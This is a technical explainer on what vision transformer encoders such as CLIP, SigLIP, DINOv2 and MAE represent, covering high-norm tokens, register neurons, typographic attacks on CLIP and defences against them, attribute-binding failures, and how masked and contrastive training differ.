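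A linear probe predicted position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones, and a linear probe that reconstructs the patch's pixels also did worse on high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier reached 17.1% accuracy with one random ordinary token, 79.1% with a high-norm token, and 87.3% with the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network detects patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

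Baxevanakis and colleagues report that the same pattern largely holds in OpenCLIP's Base model. High-norm tokens gave 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for ordinary tokens, and their pixel reconstruction error was about 70% higher. The position results are less clear. The classifier predicted the exact position slightly more often for high-norm tokens (8.2%), but its average error was larger for them.

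| Model | Training | Where researchers found high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Captions | Base and larger |
| DeiT-III | ImageNet labels | Small and larger |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation and masked prediction | Large and larger; in Base, before the last layer |
| DINO | Self-distillation | None |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions and additional losses | Base and larger |

The lack of a loss on patch tokens can't fully explain why some models have high-norm tokens. DINO's loss acts only on the class token, yet it has no high-norm tokens, while DINOv2 has them despite its loss on patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which parts of training cause them. They thought model size and training length mattered along with the training method, but size isn't decisive for every method, because OpenCLIP's Base model has at least as many high-norm tokens as its much larger Huge model.

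The answer also depends on the layer. In DINOv2's Large model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that some tokens with ordinary final norms received strong attention, and concluded that attention artifacts and high-norm tokens are different things. But they measured norms after the last layer, where this model's largest norms drop. Some of these tokens may therefore have had high norms when they entered the last attention layer.

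### A few neurons control where they appear

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found the drop in the last layer and traced the high-norm tokens to their source. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the tokens appear right after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer are consistently very active at these tokens, and similar neurons exist in earlier layers. The team called them register neurons and found them automatically, by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and keeping the ten neurons with the highest averages.

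To test whether these register neurons cause the high norms, the team copied each neuron's largest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to that patch. Copying the same large activations into random neurons had no such effect.

A further experiment suggests that a patch loses its own content when it takes on a high norm. CLIP can misclassify an object that has a misleading word written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches containing the word, the share of pictures misclassified because of the word fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the word reduced it to 7.6%.

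High norms can also move to tokens outside the image. Darcet and colleagues trained new models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch. The high norms moved from the patches to the registers. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining, by adding one token of zeros to an existing model and redirecting the register neurons to it. The table compares models with and without the added token.

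| Test | OpenCLIP | With added token | DINOv2 | With added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects from attention (overlap, %) | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| Linear probe for segmentation, ADE20K (overlap, %) | 40.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Linear probe for depth, NYUv2 (error) | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.387 | 0.378 |
| Finding objects without labels, VOC 2007 (% correct) | 30.8 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 53.8 |

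OpenCLIP changes mostly in its attention maps, and even there the share of correctly classified pixels fell slightly, from 76.0% to 74.2%. Training with registers gave similar results. The segmentation score of Darcet and colleagues' own OpenCLIP model went from 26.6% to 26.7%, while its object-finding score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. High-norm tokens make up a small share of the patches, so mislabelling them has little effect on the score of a probe that labels every patch. DINOv2 gains so much in the last row because the object-finding method compares all the patches with one another and starts from the one that resembles the fewest others, so a few odd tokens can distort its result.

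### Storage, or a place to put attention?

The probes show that high-norm tokens contain whole-image information, but not that the network uses it. The tokens may exist for another reason. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that has nothing to collect from a picture still has to put its weight somewhere. A token that always attracts attention and adds nearly the same vector each time would serve this purpose. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which very large activations in vision transformers acted as constant biases of this kind.

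Some of their results fit this account. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20% when they set the register neurons to zero without moving the activations elsewhere, but stayed at 71.3% when they moved the activations to the added token. So the model needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be one of the image patches. In DINOv2, spreading the activations over five added tokens barely changed what the last attention layer collected from them (a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the one-token version), which would be surprising if each token stored something different.

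Darcet and colleagues noticed something similar in OpenCLIP. The high-norm tokens were visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, as if the value matrix filtered them out. A head can then give such a token a large weight while adding almost nothing to its output. They based this on inspecting examples, so it may not hold for every head. The two accounts are compatible, since a token could store information in the middle layers and absorb attention in the last ones.

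### Local and global features

High-norm tokens are an extreme case, but ordinary patch tokens may also mix local and whole-image information. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to separate the two by training a sparse autoencoder on the final patch tokens of each of three CLIP models. They then asked how wide an area of the image each feature depends on, which they call its information scope.

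Their contextual dependency score compares two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their positions in the grid differ, and so do some of their surroundings. For each feature, Ro and colleagues took the five pictures that activate it most and mapped its activity over the overlap in each crop. They scaled each map to sum to one and computed the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance activity must move to turn one map into the other. The score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the overlap, averaged over the five pictures.

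In ViT-B/16, the overlap is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A feature that is active on a dog's ear in both crops scores 0. If all its activity moves to a patch five places away, it scores 5/18.4, or 0.27. The scores form one large peak near zero and some smaller ones higher up, so Ro and colleagues set a threshold between them, at 0.14 for this model. They called the 17,329 features below it local and the 7,247 above it global, out of 24,576. In ViT-L/14, only 15% of features were global.

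The displayed local features respond to a particular object or visual detail. The global features are active in scattered places, and the images that activate them most strongly often have little obvious in common. Global features are also concentrated in the high-norm tokens. In ViT-B/16, their average activation was 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on the others, while local features averaged 10.4 and 31.5, respectively.

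The name "global" implies more than the measurement shows, which is only whether a feature's activity moves when its context changes. A feature equally active on every patch of an indoor scene would be about the whole image, yet it would score 0 and count as local. The high-scoring features are better described as those whose location gives little information about the picture.

Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting one group at a time from the patch tokens and training new linear probes on what was left. CLIP ViT-L/14-336 is a version of the Large model that takes larger images.

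| Patch tokens | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unchanged | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| ViT-B/16, without global features | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| ViT-B/16, without local features | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14-336, unchanged | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| ViT-L/14-336, without global features | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| ViT-L/14-336, without local features | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

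Segmentation depends heavily on the local features and hardly at all on the global ones. This is partly because the local group is larger and accounts for nearly all the SAE activity on ordinary tokens. The depth test is weaker evidence about global features, because its probe also received the untouched class token and could get whole-image information from it.

On ImageNet, the larger model did slightly better with either group removed. Each group must contain enough information to identify the main object, and a linear classifier apparently works better with one group than with both. These classifiers used the average of the patch tokens, so the results don't show which features CLIP's own embedding uses.

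### Which layers are best for spatial tasks?

All these experiments used the output of the last layers, which may be the wrong place to look for local information. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a contrastive encoder with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters on 5.4 billion picture–text pairs, then examined each layer without further training. They report that its intermediate layers rival DINOv2's largest model on spatial tasks such as detection, depth estimation and tracking, and rival AIMv2, an encoder trained partly by captioning, on language tasks. The best layer depends on the task, and the good spatial features are not in the final output.

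Bolya and colleagues trained the network further so that its output reproduced its own intermediate features, with additional guidance from the segmentation model SAM 2. The resulting encoder reached 66.0 on COCO's standard measure of object detection (average precision for boxes), a record at the time. That score also depends on the extra training and the detector, so it doesn't measure how good the original intermediate layers were.

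The result may not extend to the original CLIP either. Bolya and colleagues credit the quality of the middle layers to their improved training recipe, which isn't purely contrastive. It includes a loss that trains the tokens of masked patches to match those of the same patches when visible, which directly encourages stable patch tokens.

The last layers of MAE specialise in reconstructing pixels, and the last layers of a contrastive encoder probably specialise in preparing a summary to match with a caption. High-norm tokens are unlikely to be the main reason the final output is worse for spatial tasks, because moving them out of OpenCLIP's patches raised segmentation scores by only 0.1 points. Most of the loss would have to come from the ordinary tokens.

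### Attention pooling in SigLIP

SigLIP has no class token, so any whole-image information its layers compute before the pooling step must be stored in the patch tokens. SigLIP computes its embedding from the final patch tokens, so, unlike CLIP's, these tokens receive a training signal. But shuffling them would not change the embedding, so SigLIP's loss does no more than CLIP's to keep local information in the token for the patch it came from.

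The published comparison of the two designs measures accuracy. When Bolya and colleagues added SigLIP-style pooling to their encoder, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by an average of 0.9 points across six benchmarks that include harder versions of ImageNet. Their smaller models worked best when the pooling also took a class token as input.

Ro and colleagues found high-norm tokens in the last layer of all three SigLIP 2 sizes they examined, so attention pooling evidently doesn't prevent them. In the Base model, attention on these tokens shifted far more between the two crops than attention on other tokens. Removing the global features from that model changed its segmentation score from 35.6% to 35.4%, while removing the local ones reduced it to 16.9%, much as in CLIP. It is less certain that the original SigLIP has high-norm tokens, because it was trained without SigLIP 2's additional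 losses.

### What a heat map shows

A bright spot on a heat map over patches means that the token at that position has a high score, but the evidence may have come from elsewhere in the image. Suppose a photograph shows a dog under a clear sky, and one sky token has a high norm and contains information about the whole scene. An attention map may be bright at that token, and so may a map of how well each token matches "dog". Even an exact decomposition of CLIP's embedding can correctly attribute part of the "dog" score to the sky token, although earlier layers carried that information there from the dog.

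Jiang and colleagues found that high-norm tokens from CLIP also attract the attention of the language model in a version of LLaVA, a vision-language model. Adding a test-time register to the encoder gave cleaner attention maps, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. One can check a bright spot by looking at the token's norm in several layers or by shifting the crop by one patch. If the spot jumps to a different part of the picture, it probably doesn't mark an object.

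Heat maps can mislead for reasons unrelated to high norms. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by its dot product with a direction for a concept such as "animal" or "person". In the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror produced fairly high "person" scores on the dog. On a dataset of surfaces and materials, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens from pictures without it, even in the best layer.

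The few highest scores alone showed more reliably than the average over all tokens whether a COCO picture contained a concept. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average. But a dot product also grows with the length (norm) of the token vector, so in an encoder with high-norm tokens, some of the highest scores may belong to patches of empty background.

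## What do CLIP's errors with written words and word order show?

CLIP can choose the wrong caption for an image even when the image's embedding contains the right answer, because that information may not affect which caption scores highest. Two well-studied errors help to distinguish this failure from cases where the encoder has lost the information. CLIP may classify an object by a word written next to it, and it often can't tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere".

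### Written words that override objects

The credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* record that Alec Radford first noticed CLIP learning to read and suggested fooling it with text. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known demonstration, in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. The word "pizza" similarly made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and pointed out that they need only pen and paper. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that written labels reduce accuracy more for CLIP than for standard image classifiers.

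Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suspected that CLIP learns to confuse written words with the things they name because the text on products and signs in its training pictures often names the thing beside it. They first checked whether the image encoder links a written word to its meaning, by using that encoder alone to match ImageNet photographs to pictures of the class names written on a white background. This gave the right class for 10.6% of photographs, compared with 56.7% using the text encoder and 0.1% by chance.

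CLIP can also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of a real word, it found the matching text among 20,000 candidates 76.4% of the time. For random strings of letters, the figure was 61.8%.

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP's embedding separates reading from object recognition by training a matrix W that maps image and text embeddings into a smaller space. The "forget to spell" version moves the embedding of a photograph with a pasted word towards that of the same photograph without it, and away from that of the word. The "learn to spell" version does the opposite. A penalty keeps the rows of W nearly perpendicular and close to length 1, so W mainly selects directions and can't stretch them much.

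The "forget to spell" matrix, which keeps 256 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels. It lowered accuracy on the ordinary pictures in ImageNet from 56.7% to 50.4%. The "learn to spell" matrix keeps only 64 dimensions, but accuracy at reading cropped photographs of words was 61.2% with it, against 63.0% with the full embedding. Reading therefore takes up a small part of the embedding and is largely separable from object recognition. The drop on ImageNet may mean that the two overlap, or just that 256 dimensions are too few.

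Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained one extra vector that goes before the class name in the text encoder's input. Average accuracy on photographs containing real written labels rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on ordinary datasets fell only from 61.6% to 60.9%. The image embeddings did not change, so for the photographs that were newly classified correctly, they must already have contained enough information to identify the object.

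### The attention heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where the written word enters the class token. They pasted wrong class names at random positions on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained two linear probes after every layer of several OpenCLIP models, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly, and was above 99% by the last layer in every model.

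Only attention can carry the word from the patches to the class token, so they scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to patches that goes to patches containing text. If the class token gives 0.40 of its attention to itself, 0.45 to text patches and 0.15 to other patches, the head scores 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. In ViT-B, a few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network, and the word became readable only after these heads.

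The pictures used for scoring always had the text at the bottom, so a head that favours the bottom of any picture would also score well. The next step should filter out such heads. Hufe and colleagues went down the ranking and set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head in the removal set only if removing it improved accuracy on pictures with words in random places, and they stopped before ordinary accuracy fell by a full point. The set contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

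The table shows accuracy in percent for OpenCLIP's ViT-L, with Defense-Prefix retrained for the same model.

| Test pictures | Original | Defense-Prefix | Reading heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels, RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Real labels, Materzyńska and colleagues' set | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| Real labels, PAINT | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet-100 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
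| Ordinary, Food-101 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary, Aircraft | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

Removing the heads raised the same model's accuracy on ImageNet-100 with pasted words from 51.9% to 72.2%, closing about three quarters of the gap to its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The results on real labels vary a lot between datasets, two of which have fewer than 200 pictures.

Changing the attention in the selected heads, without deleting anything, also supports the causal claim. In the highest-scoring head of ViT-B, the class token attends more to the patches when a picture contains text. Some ordinary photographs had the same effect, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. Hufe and colleagues found that forcing the class token to attend more to itself in the selected heads reduced the pasted word's influence, and forcing it to attend less to itself increased that influence.

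Removing these heads stops the word from reaching the class token but leaves it in the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues therefore warn that the method may not protect systems such as LLaVA, which use the patch tokens. Reading and seeing may also be separate in components smaller than heads. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how CLIP and DINO encoders recognise icons for abstract ideas such as "angry", and reports that icons containing words take a distinct route through text-related features.

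### Does SigLIP make the same mistake?

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 image–text models on 1,162 photographs of objects with a handwritten sticky note beside them. Each model chose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The control photographs had the writing covered in the note's colour. Accuracy was 26 points lower on average when the writing was visible.

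| Encoder | Training data | Writing covered (%) | Writing visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 |

With two options, a model that scores below 50% follows the note more often than the object. OpenAI's original models score below 50%, while SigLIP still follows the note in nearly one photograph in five.

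SigLIP's advantage may not come from its sigmoid loss. Among models trained on the same set of captions, SigLIP versions averaged 75.8% and CLIP versions 69.0%, a smaller difference than in the table. The two designs also differ in how they pool the picture. Training data can matter more. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained with the same method, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on the dataset. A version trained on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches for their captions scored 71.2%, compared with 88.7% for one trained on the unfiltered collection. Such a filter probably favours pictures in which the caption's words are visible, which would teach the next model to rely on those words. Model size had no noticeable effect.

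The 81.4% figure may not apply to SigLIP 2, because it was also trained on other tasks. One of them, captioning, might even strengthen the reliance on written words, since reading a sign helps a model write a caption that quotes it.

LLaVA's results show that a complete system can score much higher than its image encoder does alone. All the LLaVA versions in the test use an OpenAI CLIP encoder that scores only 33.9% when it chooses labels itself. LLaVA scored about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The patch tokens must therefore preserve much of the information about the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. In the same test, GPT-4o scored 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1%. However, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on the sticky notes brought no clear improvement.

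### Which thing is red?

The second error concerns binding, or connecting each property with the right object. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a test called ARO from photographs with labelled objects. They cropped each photograph to two objects and wrote a correct caption and one with the properties swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". An answer counts as right if the correct caption has the higher cosine similarity to the image, so guessing would score 50%.

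CLIP chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 such cases, while BLIP, another image–text model, reached 88%. CLIP scored 63% on captions with a swapped relation, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

In a further test, the model had to pick the original caption from a set that also contained four versions with the words reordered. Chance is 20%, and CLIP picked correctly for 46% of COCO pictures and 59% of pictures in Flickr30k, another captioned collection. A pure bag-of-words model, which represents only which words occur, would score all five captions the same, so CLIP is sensitive to word order to some extent. But that doesn't show that it matches the order to the picture, because a text encoder could lead it to score natural phrasing higher than an odd phrase like "open cat" whatever the picture contains.

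Artificial scenes avoid this problem, since a red cube is as plausible as a blue one. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with coloured shapes, and two sets of rendered animals. CLIP picked the correct caption over the swapped one 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% to 51% of the time on the animals, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

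### Why training seldom corrects this

CLIP's loss compares a caption only with the other captions in its batch. To tell a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere from a picture of a dog, the model only needs to represent which objects and colours are present. Suppose the text encoder gives the same embedding to the correct caption and to one with the colours swapped. If both are in the batch and every other caption scores much lower, the picture's row contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. If the swapped caption is absent, failing to link each colour to its object does not increase the loss.

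If one caption in a million were the swapped version, a batch of 32,768 would contain it about 3% of the time, so the average loss would be only about 0.02 per picture. SigLIP's loss has the same weakness. When the two captions tie, the model can do no better than score both zero, which gives a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, but again only in the rare batch that contains both.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they shuffled the words of every caption in standard retrieval tests. Most models lost little accuracy, so a model can do well on such tests without using word order. They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding swapped captions and similar pictures to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on properties, up from CLIP's 62%, and 81% on relations, up from 63%, without a substantial loss on ordinary tasks. It also reached 86% and 91% on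 the two tests with reordered words, although some of that gain may come from learning to recognise scrambled captions, which resemble the swapped captions it saw in training.

### The encoders know more than the comparison uses

CLIP's failure could arise in either encoder or in the comparison between their embeddings. To separate these possibilities, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on image and caption embeddings separately. For scenes with two objects, each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube or the sphere. They tested the probes on pairings of colour and object absent from the training data. On CLEVR, accuracy was 96% for images and 100% for captions.

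They compare this with a chance level of 12%, for eight colours, which is too low a standard. A probe that could detect red and blue in the scene, but not which object was which colour, could still guess right half the time. A better control is the set of encoders they trained to recognise the colours without assigning them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. Probes on CLIP's embeddings score higher, clearly so for pictures, so the embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

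A small example shows how both encoders can hold the information while the cosine misses it. Let the first coordinate stand for the objects and colours present, and let each encoder store the pairing in a different coordinate:

picture of a red cube and a blue sphere = (1, 0.5, 0)

correct caption = (1, 0, 0.5)

swapped caption = (1, 0, −0.5)

All three vectors have the same length, and both captions have a cosine of 0.8 with the picture. If we exchange the second and third coordinates within each caption vector, without training either encoder further, the correct caption's cosine rises to 1.0 and the swapped caption's falls to 0.6.

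Koishigarina and colleagues made the same kind of correction in CLIP with a matrix A. They froze both encoders, replaced the score x·y with x·Ay, and trained A using swapped captions. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on new CLEVR scenes, and from 53% to 97% and from 50% to 94% on the two animal sets. The directions used by the picture probes and the caption probes also moved closer together, with the cosine between them on CLEVR rising from 0.20 to 0.75. The correction slightly lowered accuracy at classifying pictures of single objects.

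These experiments used CLIP. The argument about rare swapped captions also applies to SigLIP's loss, so SigLIP probably has a similar weakness, but the argument doesn't show whether a matrix could repair it. The prediction is less clear for SigLIP 2 because it is also trained to write captions. A model that has to write "a red cube and a blue sphere" from a picture is penalised for every misplaced colour, so captioning directly encourages binding in a way that the contrastive loss does not.

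### What is missing and what goes unread

When a note reading "iPod" makes CLIP label an apple as an iPod, the embedding usually still contains information about the apple, but the word contributes more to the score. Changing the text side or removing a few attention heads can make the apple outweigh the word again. When an image contains two coloured shapes, which colour goes with which shape barely affects the score until the embeddings are realigned. In both cases, changing how the model uses its existing information recovers much of the lost accuracy, so the information must have been present.

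Absence of information is harder to establish than its presence, because a poor probe score doesn't prove that an embedding lacks the information. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to the CLEVR scenes, probe accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% on image embeddings but stayed above 80% on caption embeddings. The image encoder may lose some pairings of objects and attributes in crowded scenes, or it may mix them in a way that requires a more powerful probe to detect.

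Some binding information survives even there. Another probe detected a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. A model could solve this without binding by counting one more red object than cubes, but CLIP is unlikely to count that exactly. LLaVA-1.5 had done poorly on this kind of search in earlier work by Campbell and colleagues, so a language model evidently doesn't always use the information its encoder provides.

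The evidence that CLIP has information about which property belongs to which object is weaker for real photographs. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's property test only from 63% to 69%, and NegCLIP, which retrained both encoders, reached 71%. BLIP scored 88%, so much higher accuracy is possible with these photographs and captions. CLIP's image encoder may therefore discard many of the pairings in natural scenes, though COCO's captions may also have been too few or too simple to teach either model to use them.

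## How do masked image modelling representations differ?

Masked image modelling, unlike CLIP's loss, rewards an image encoder for keeping much of what captions leave out, because the model has to fill in the hidden part of a photograph from the colours, edges and positions around it.

### How MAE fills in a picture

Take a photograph that a vision transformer cuts into 196 patches. One training step of MAE goes as follows:

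1. Choose 147 of the patches (75%) at random and remove them.
2. Run the encoder on the 49 remaining patches, each with its position vector, and on a class token.
3. Insert a placeholder for every missing patch. All placeholders are the same learned vector, so add position vectors again to tell them apart.
4. Run the decoder, a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 512, on the full set of tokens, and map each output to the 768 colour values of a patch.
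5. Compare the predicted colours with the real ones at the hidden patches, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.

The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches:

L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ (1/768) ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the set M of hidden patches, xᵢ holds the true colour values of patch i, and x̂ᵢ holds the predicted ones. In *Exploring the Coordination of Frequency and Attention in Masked Image Modeling*, Gui, Chen and colleagues (2022) write the general form with either absolute or squared differences, since methods vary. Including the visible patches lowered accuracy by about half a point, so He and colleagues left them out of the sum.

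Squared error favours blurred guesses when a model can't tell exactly what a hidden patch contains. Suppose the patch has only two pixels, and the rest of the picture suggests a stripe but not which side is dark. The true values are (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Predicting either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.25. The loss therefore rewards fine detail only where the visible patches help to determine it.

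After training, He and colleagues discard the decoder and run the encoder on all 196 patches. During training, the encoder processed only incomplete pictures, with no placeholders for the missing patches. When they included the placeholders in the encoder's training input, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute this to the mismatch between training, where most of the input is placeholders, and later use, where none of it is. SimMIM puts placeholders into its encoder, so findings about SimMIM may not fully apply to MAE.

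### Masked and contrastive training on the same pictures

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares SimMIM with MoCo v3, an image-only contrastive method. Both models are ViT-B/16 and were trained on ImageNet without labels. MoCo v3 learns to match two altered views of one photograph and to distinguish them from views of other photographs. The paper uses "contrastive learning" to mean this kind of training, so its results don't automatically apply to CLIP.

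The first measurement was attention distance, the average distance from a token to the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. A token that gives 0.7 of its attention to itself, 0.2 to the patch next to it and 0.1 to a patch ten places away has an attention distance of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2 patches. MoCo's distances were much larger than SimMIM's, especially in the later layers.

MoCo's tokens also tended to look at the same places as one another. To measure this, Park and colleagues used the normalised mutual information between the token that attends (the query, q) and the token that receives the attention (the key, k):

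NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing q reduces the uncertainty about k, and H is the entropy, the uncertainty about each one alone. Every query counts equally, so with N tokens the joint probability of q and k is the attention weight divided by N. Four cases with two tokens show how the measure behaves:

| Attention of token 1 to tokens 1 and 2 | Attention of token 2 to tokens 1 and 2 | NMI |
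|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

When the two rows of attention are identical, knowing which token is attending doesn't help to predict where the attention goes, so the mutual information is zero. When each token attends only to itself, the query determines the key completely, so the mutual information and both entropies are log 2 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if each token attends only to the other, so the measure reflects how much attention depends on the query, not how close the attended token is.

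In the later layers, MoCo scored much lower than SimMIM. MoCo's attention maps in these layers show nearly the same outline of the main object, regardless of the starting patch or the head. Park and colleagues call this a collapse into homogeneity. It doesn't affect the whole network, since some heads in MoCo's third layer score close to 1.

If an attention layer computes the same weighted sum for every token, it adds nearly the same vector to each. Suppose a picture has two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer adds (5, 5) to both. The distance between them stays the same, but their average moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (5.5, 5.5). If the layer adds a different vector to another picture's tokens, the two pictures become easier to tell apart, but the tokens within each picture don't.

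Park and colleagues measured both kinds of spread with singular values, which show how far a set of vectors extends along successive perpendicular directions. Over the tokens of a single picture, the singular values hardly grew from layer to layer in MoCo, and sometimes shrank, while in SimMIM they grew until the last few layers. When the researchers averaged each picture's tokens into one vector and compared pictures, MoCo's singular values grew a lot and SimMIM's barely changed.

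They also applied a Fourier transform to the grid of tokens, which separates slow changes across the picture (low frequencies) from abrupt ones (high frequencies). High frequencies were much weaker in MoCo. The paper links low frequencies with shape and high ones with texture, but the link is loose. The highest frequency on this grid alternates between neighbouring patches, so one full cycle covers 32 pixels, and the measure can't show much about finer texture. Weak high frequencies also partly reflect the similarity between MoCo's tokens, which was already reported, since a picture with identical tokens would have no frequencies above zero.

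Tests with altered images are better evidence about texture. Stylized ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the shapes. With a linear classifier on top, MoCo relied more on shape than a supervised transformer did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. High-frequency noise in the images also lowered SimMIM's accuracy considerably more than MoCo's. Fine-tuning reduced both differences but didn't eliminate them.

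DINO and a variant of SimCLR behaved like MoCo on the two attention measures, while MAE and BEiT behaved like SimMIM. Park and colleagues didn't repeat the texture tests on those models. They did restrict MoCo's attention to a small window around each patch. As the window shrank, linear probe accuracy fell and fine-tuned accuracy rose, so local attention seems to cause part of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of training.

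Their conclusion that contrastive training suits patch-by-patch tasks poorly is less well supported. Masked models did better at object detection with fine-tuning. But in their own results on ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every pixel of a scene, the contrastive model MoCo had an overlap of 39.7%, against 35.4% for the masked model SimMIM.

### Which differences hold for CLIP?

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models: CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, BEiT and a supervised model trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, the supervised model on a larger version of ImageNet, and the other four on a smaller version.

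In CLIP's last layers, all heads have long attention distances, as they do in DINO, MoCo and the supervised model, whereas MAE and BEiT still have a mixture of short-range and long-range heads. Walmer and colleagues compared 20 models of various sizes and found that the order of local and global processing depended mainly on the training method and hardly at all on model size or patch size.

The late class tokens of DINO and MoCo attend mostly to the main object, whereas CLIP's class token, from about the middle of the network onward, attends to a few scattered patches. These patches are the same across almost all heads and layers but change from image to image. The supervised model has this pattern too. Walmer and colleagues suggested that these layers have finished processing the layout of the scene and are computing the final output. A likelier explanation is the high-norm tokens that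 Darcet and colleagues described a year later, since DINO has neither these tokens nor the scattered pattern.

The preference for shape over texture may not carry over to CLIP either. MoCo's training blurs some views, removes the colour from others and requires the encoder to match them with unaltered ones, which discourages reliance on fine detail. CLIP's training only crops its images. Walmer and colleagues didn't test any of the models for this preference.

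Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two encoders arrange the same set of pictures. In a CKA comparison of the final layers of 20 models, the class tokens group by training method. The CLIP models form a separate group, MAE pairs with BEiT, and DINO pairs with MoCo. Among the six Base models, however, MAE's class token is as similar to those of DINO and MoCo as to BEiT's.

MAE's patch tokens are highly similar to those of DINO and MoCo, but CLIP's resemble hardly any other model's. Walmer and colleagues suggest that CLIP's final patch tokens are inconsistent because its loss acts only on the class token. That can't be the full explanation, because DINO's loss also acts only on the class token. High-norm tokens might contribute.

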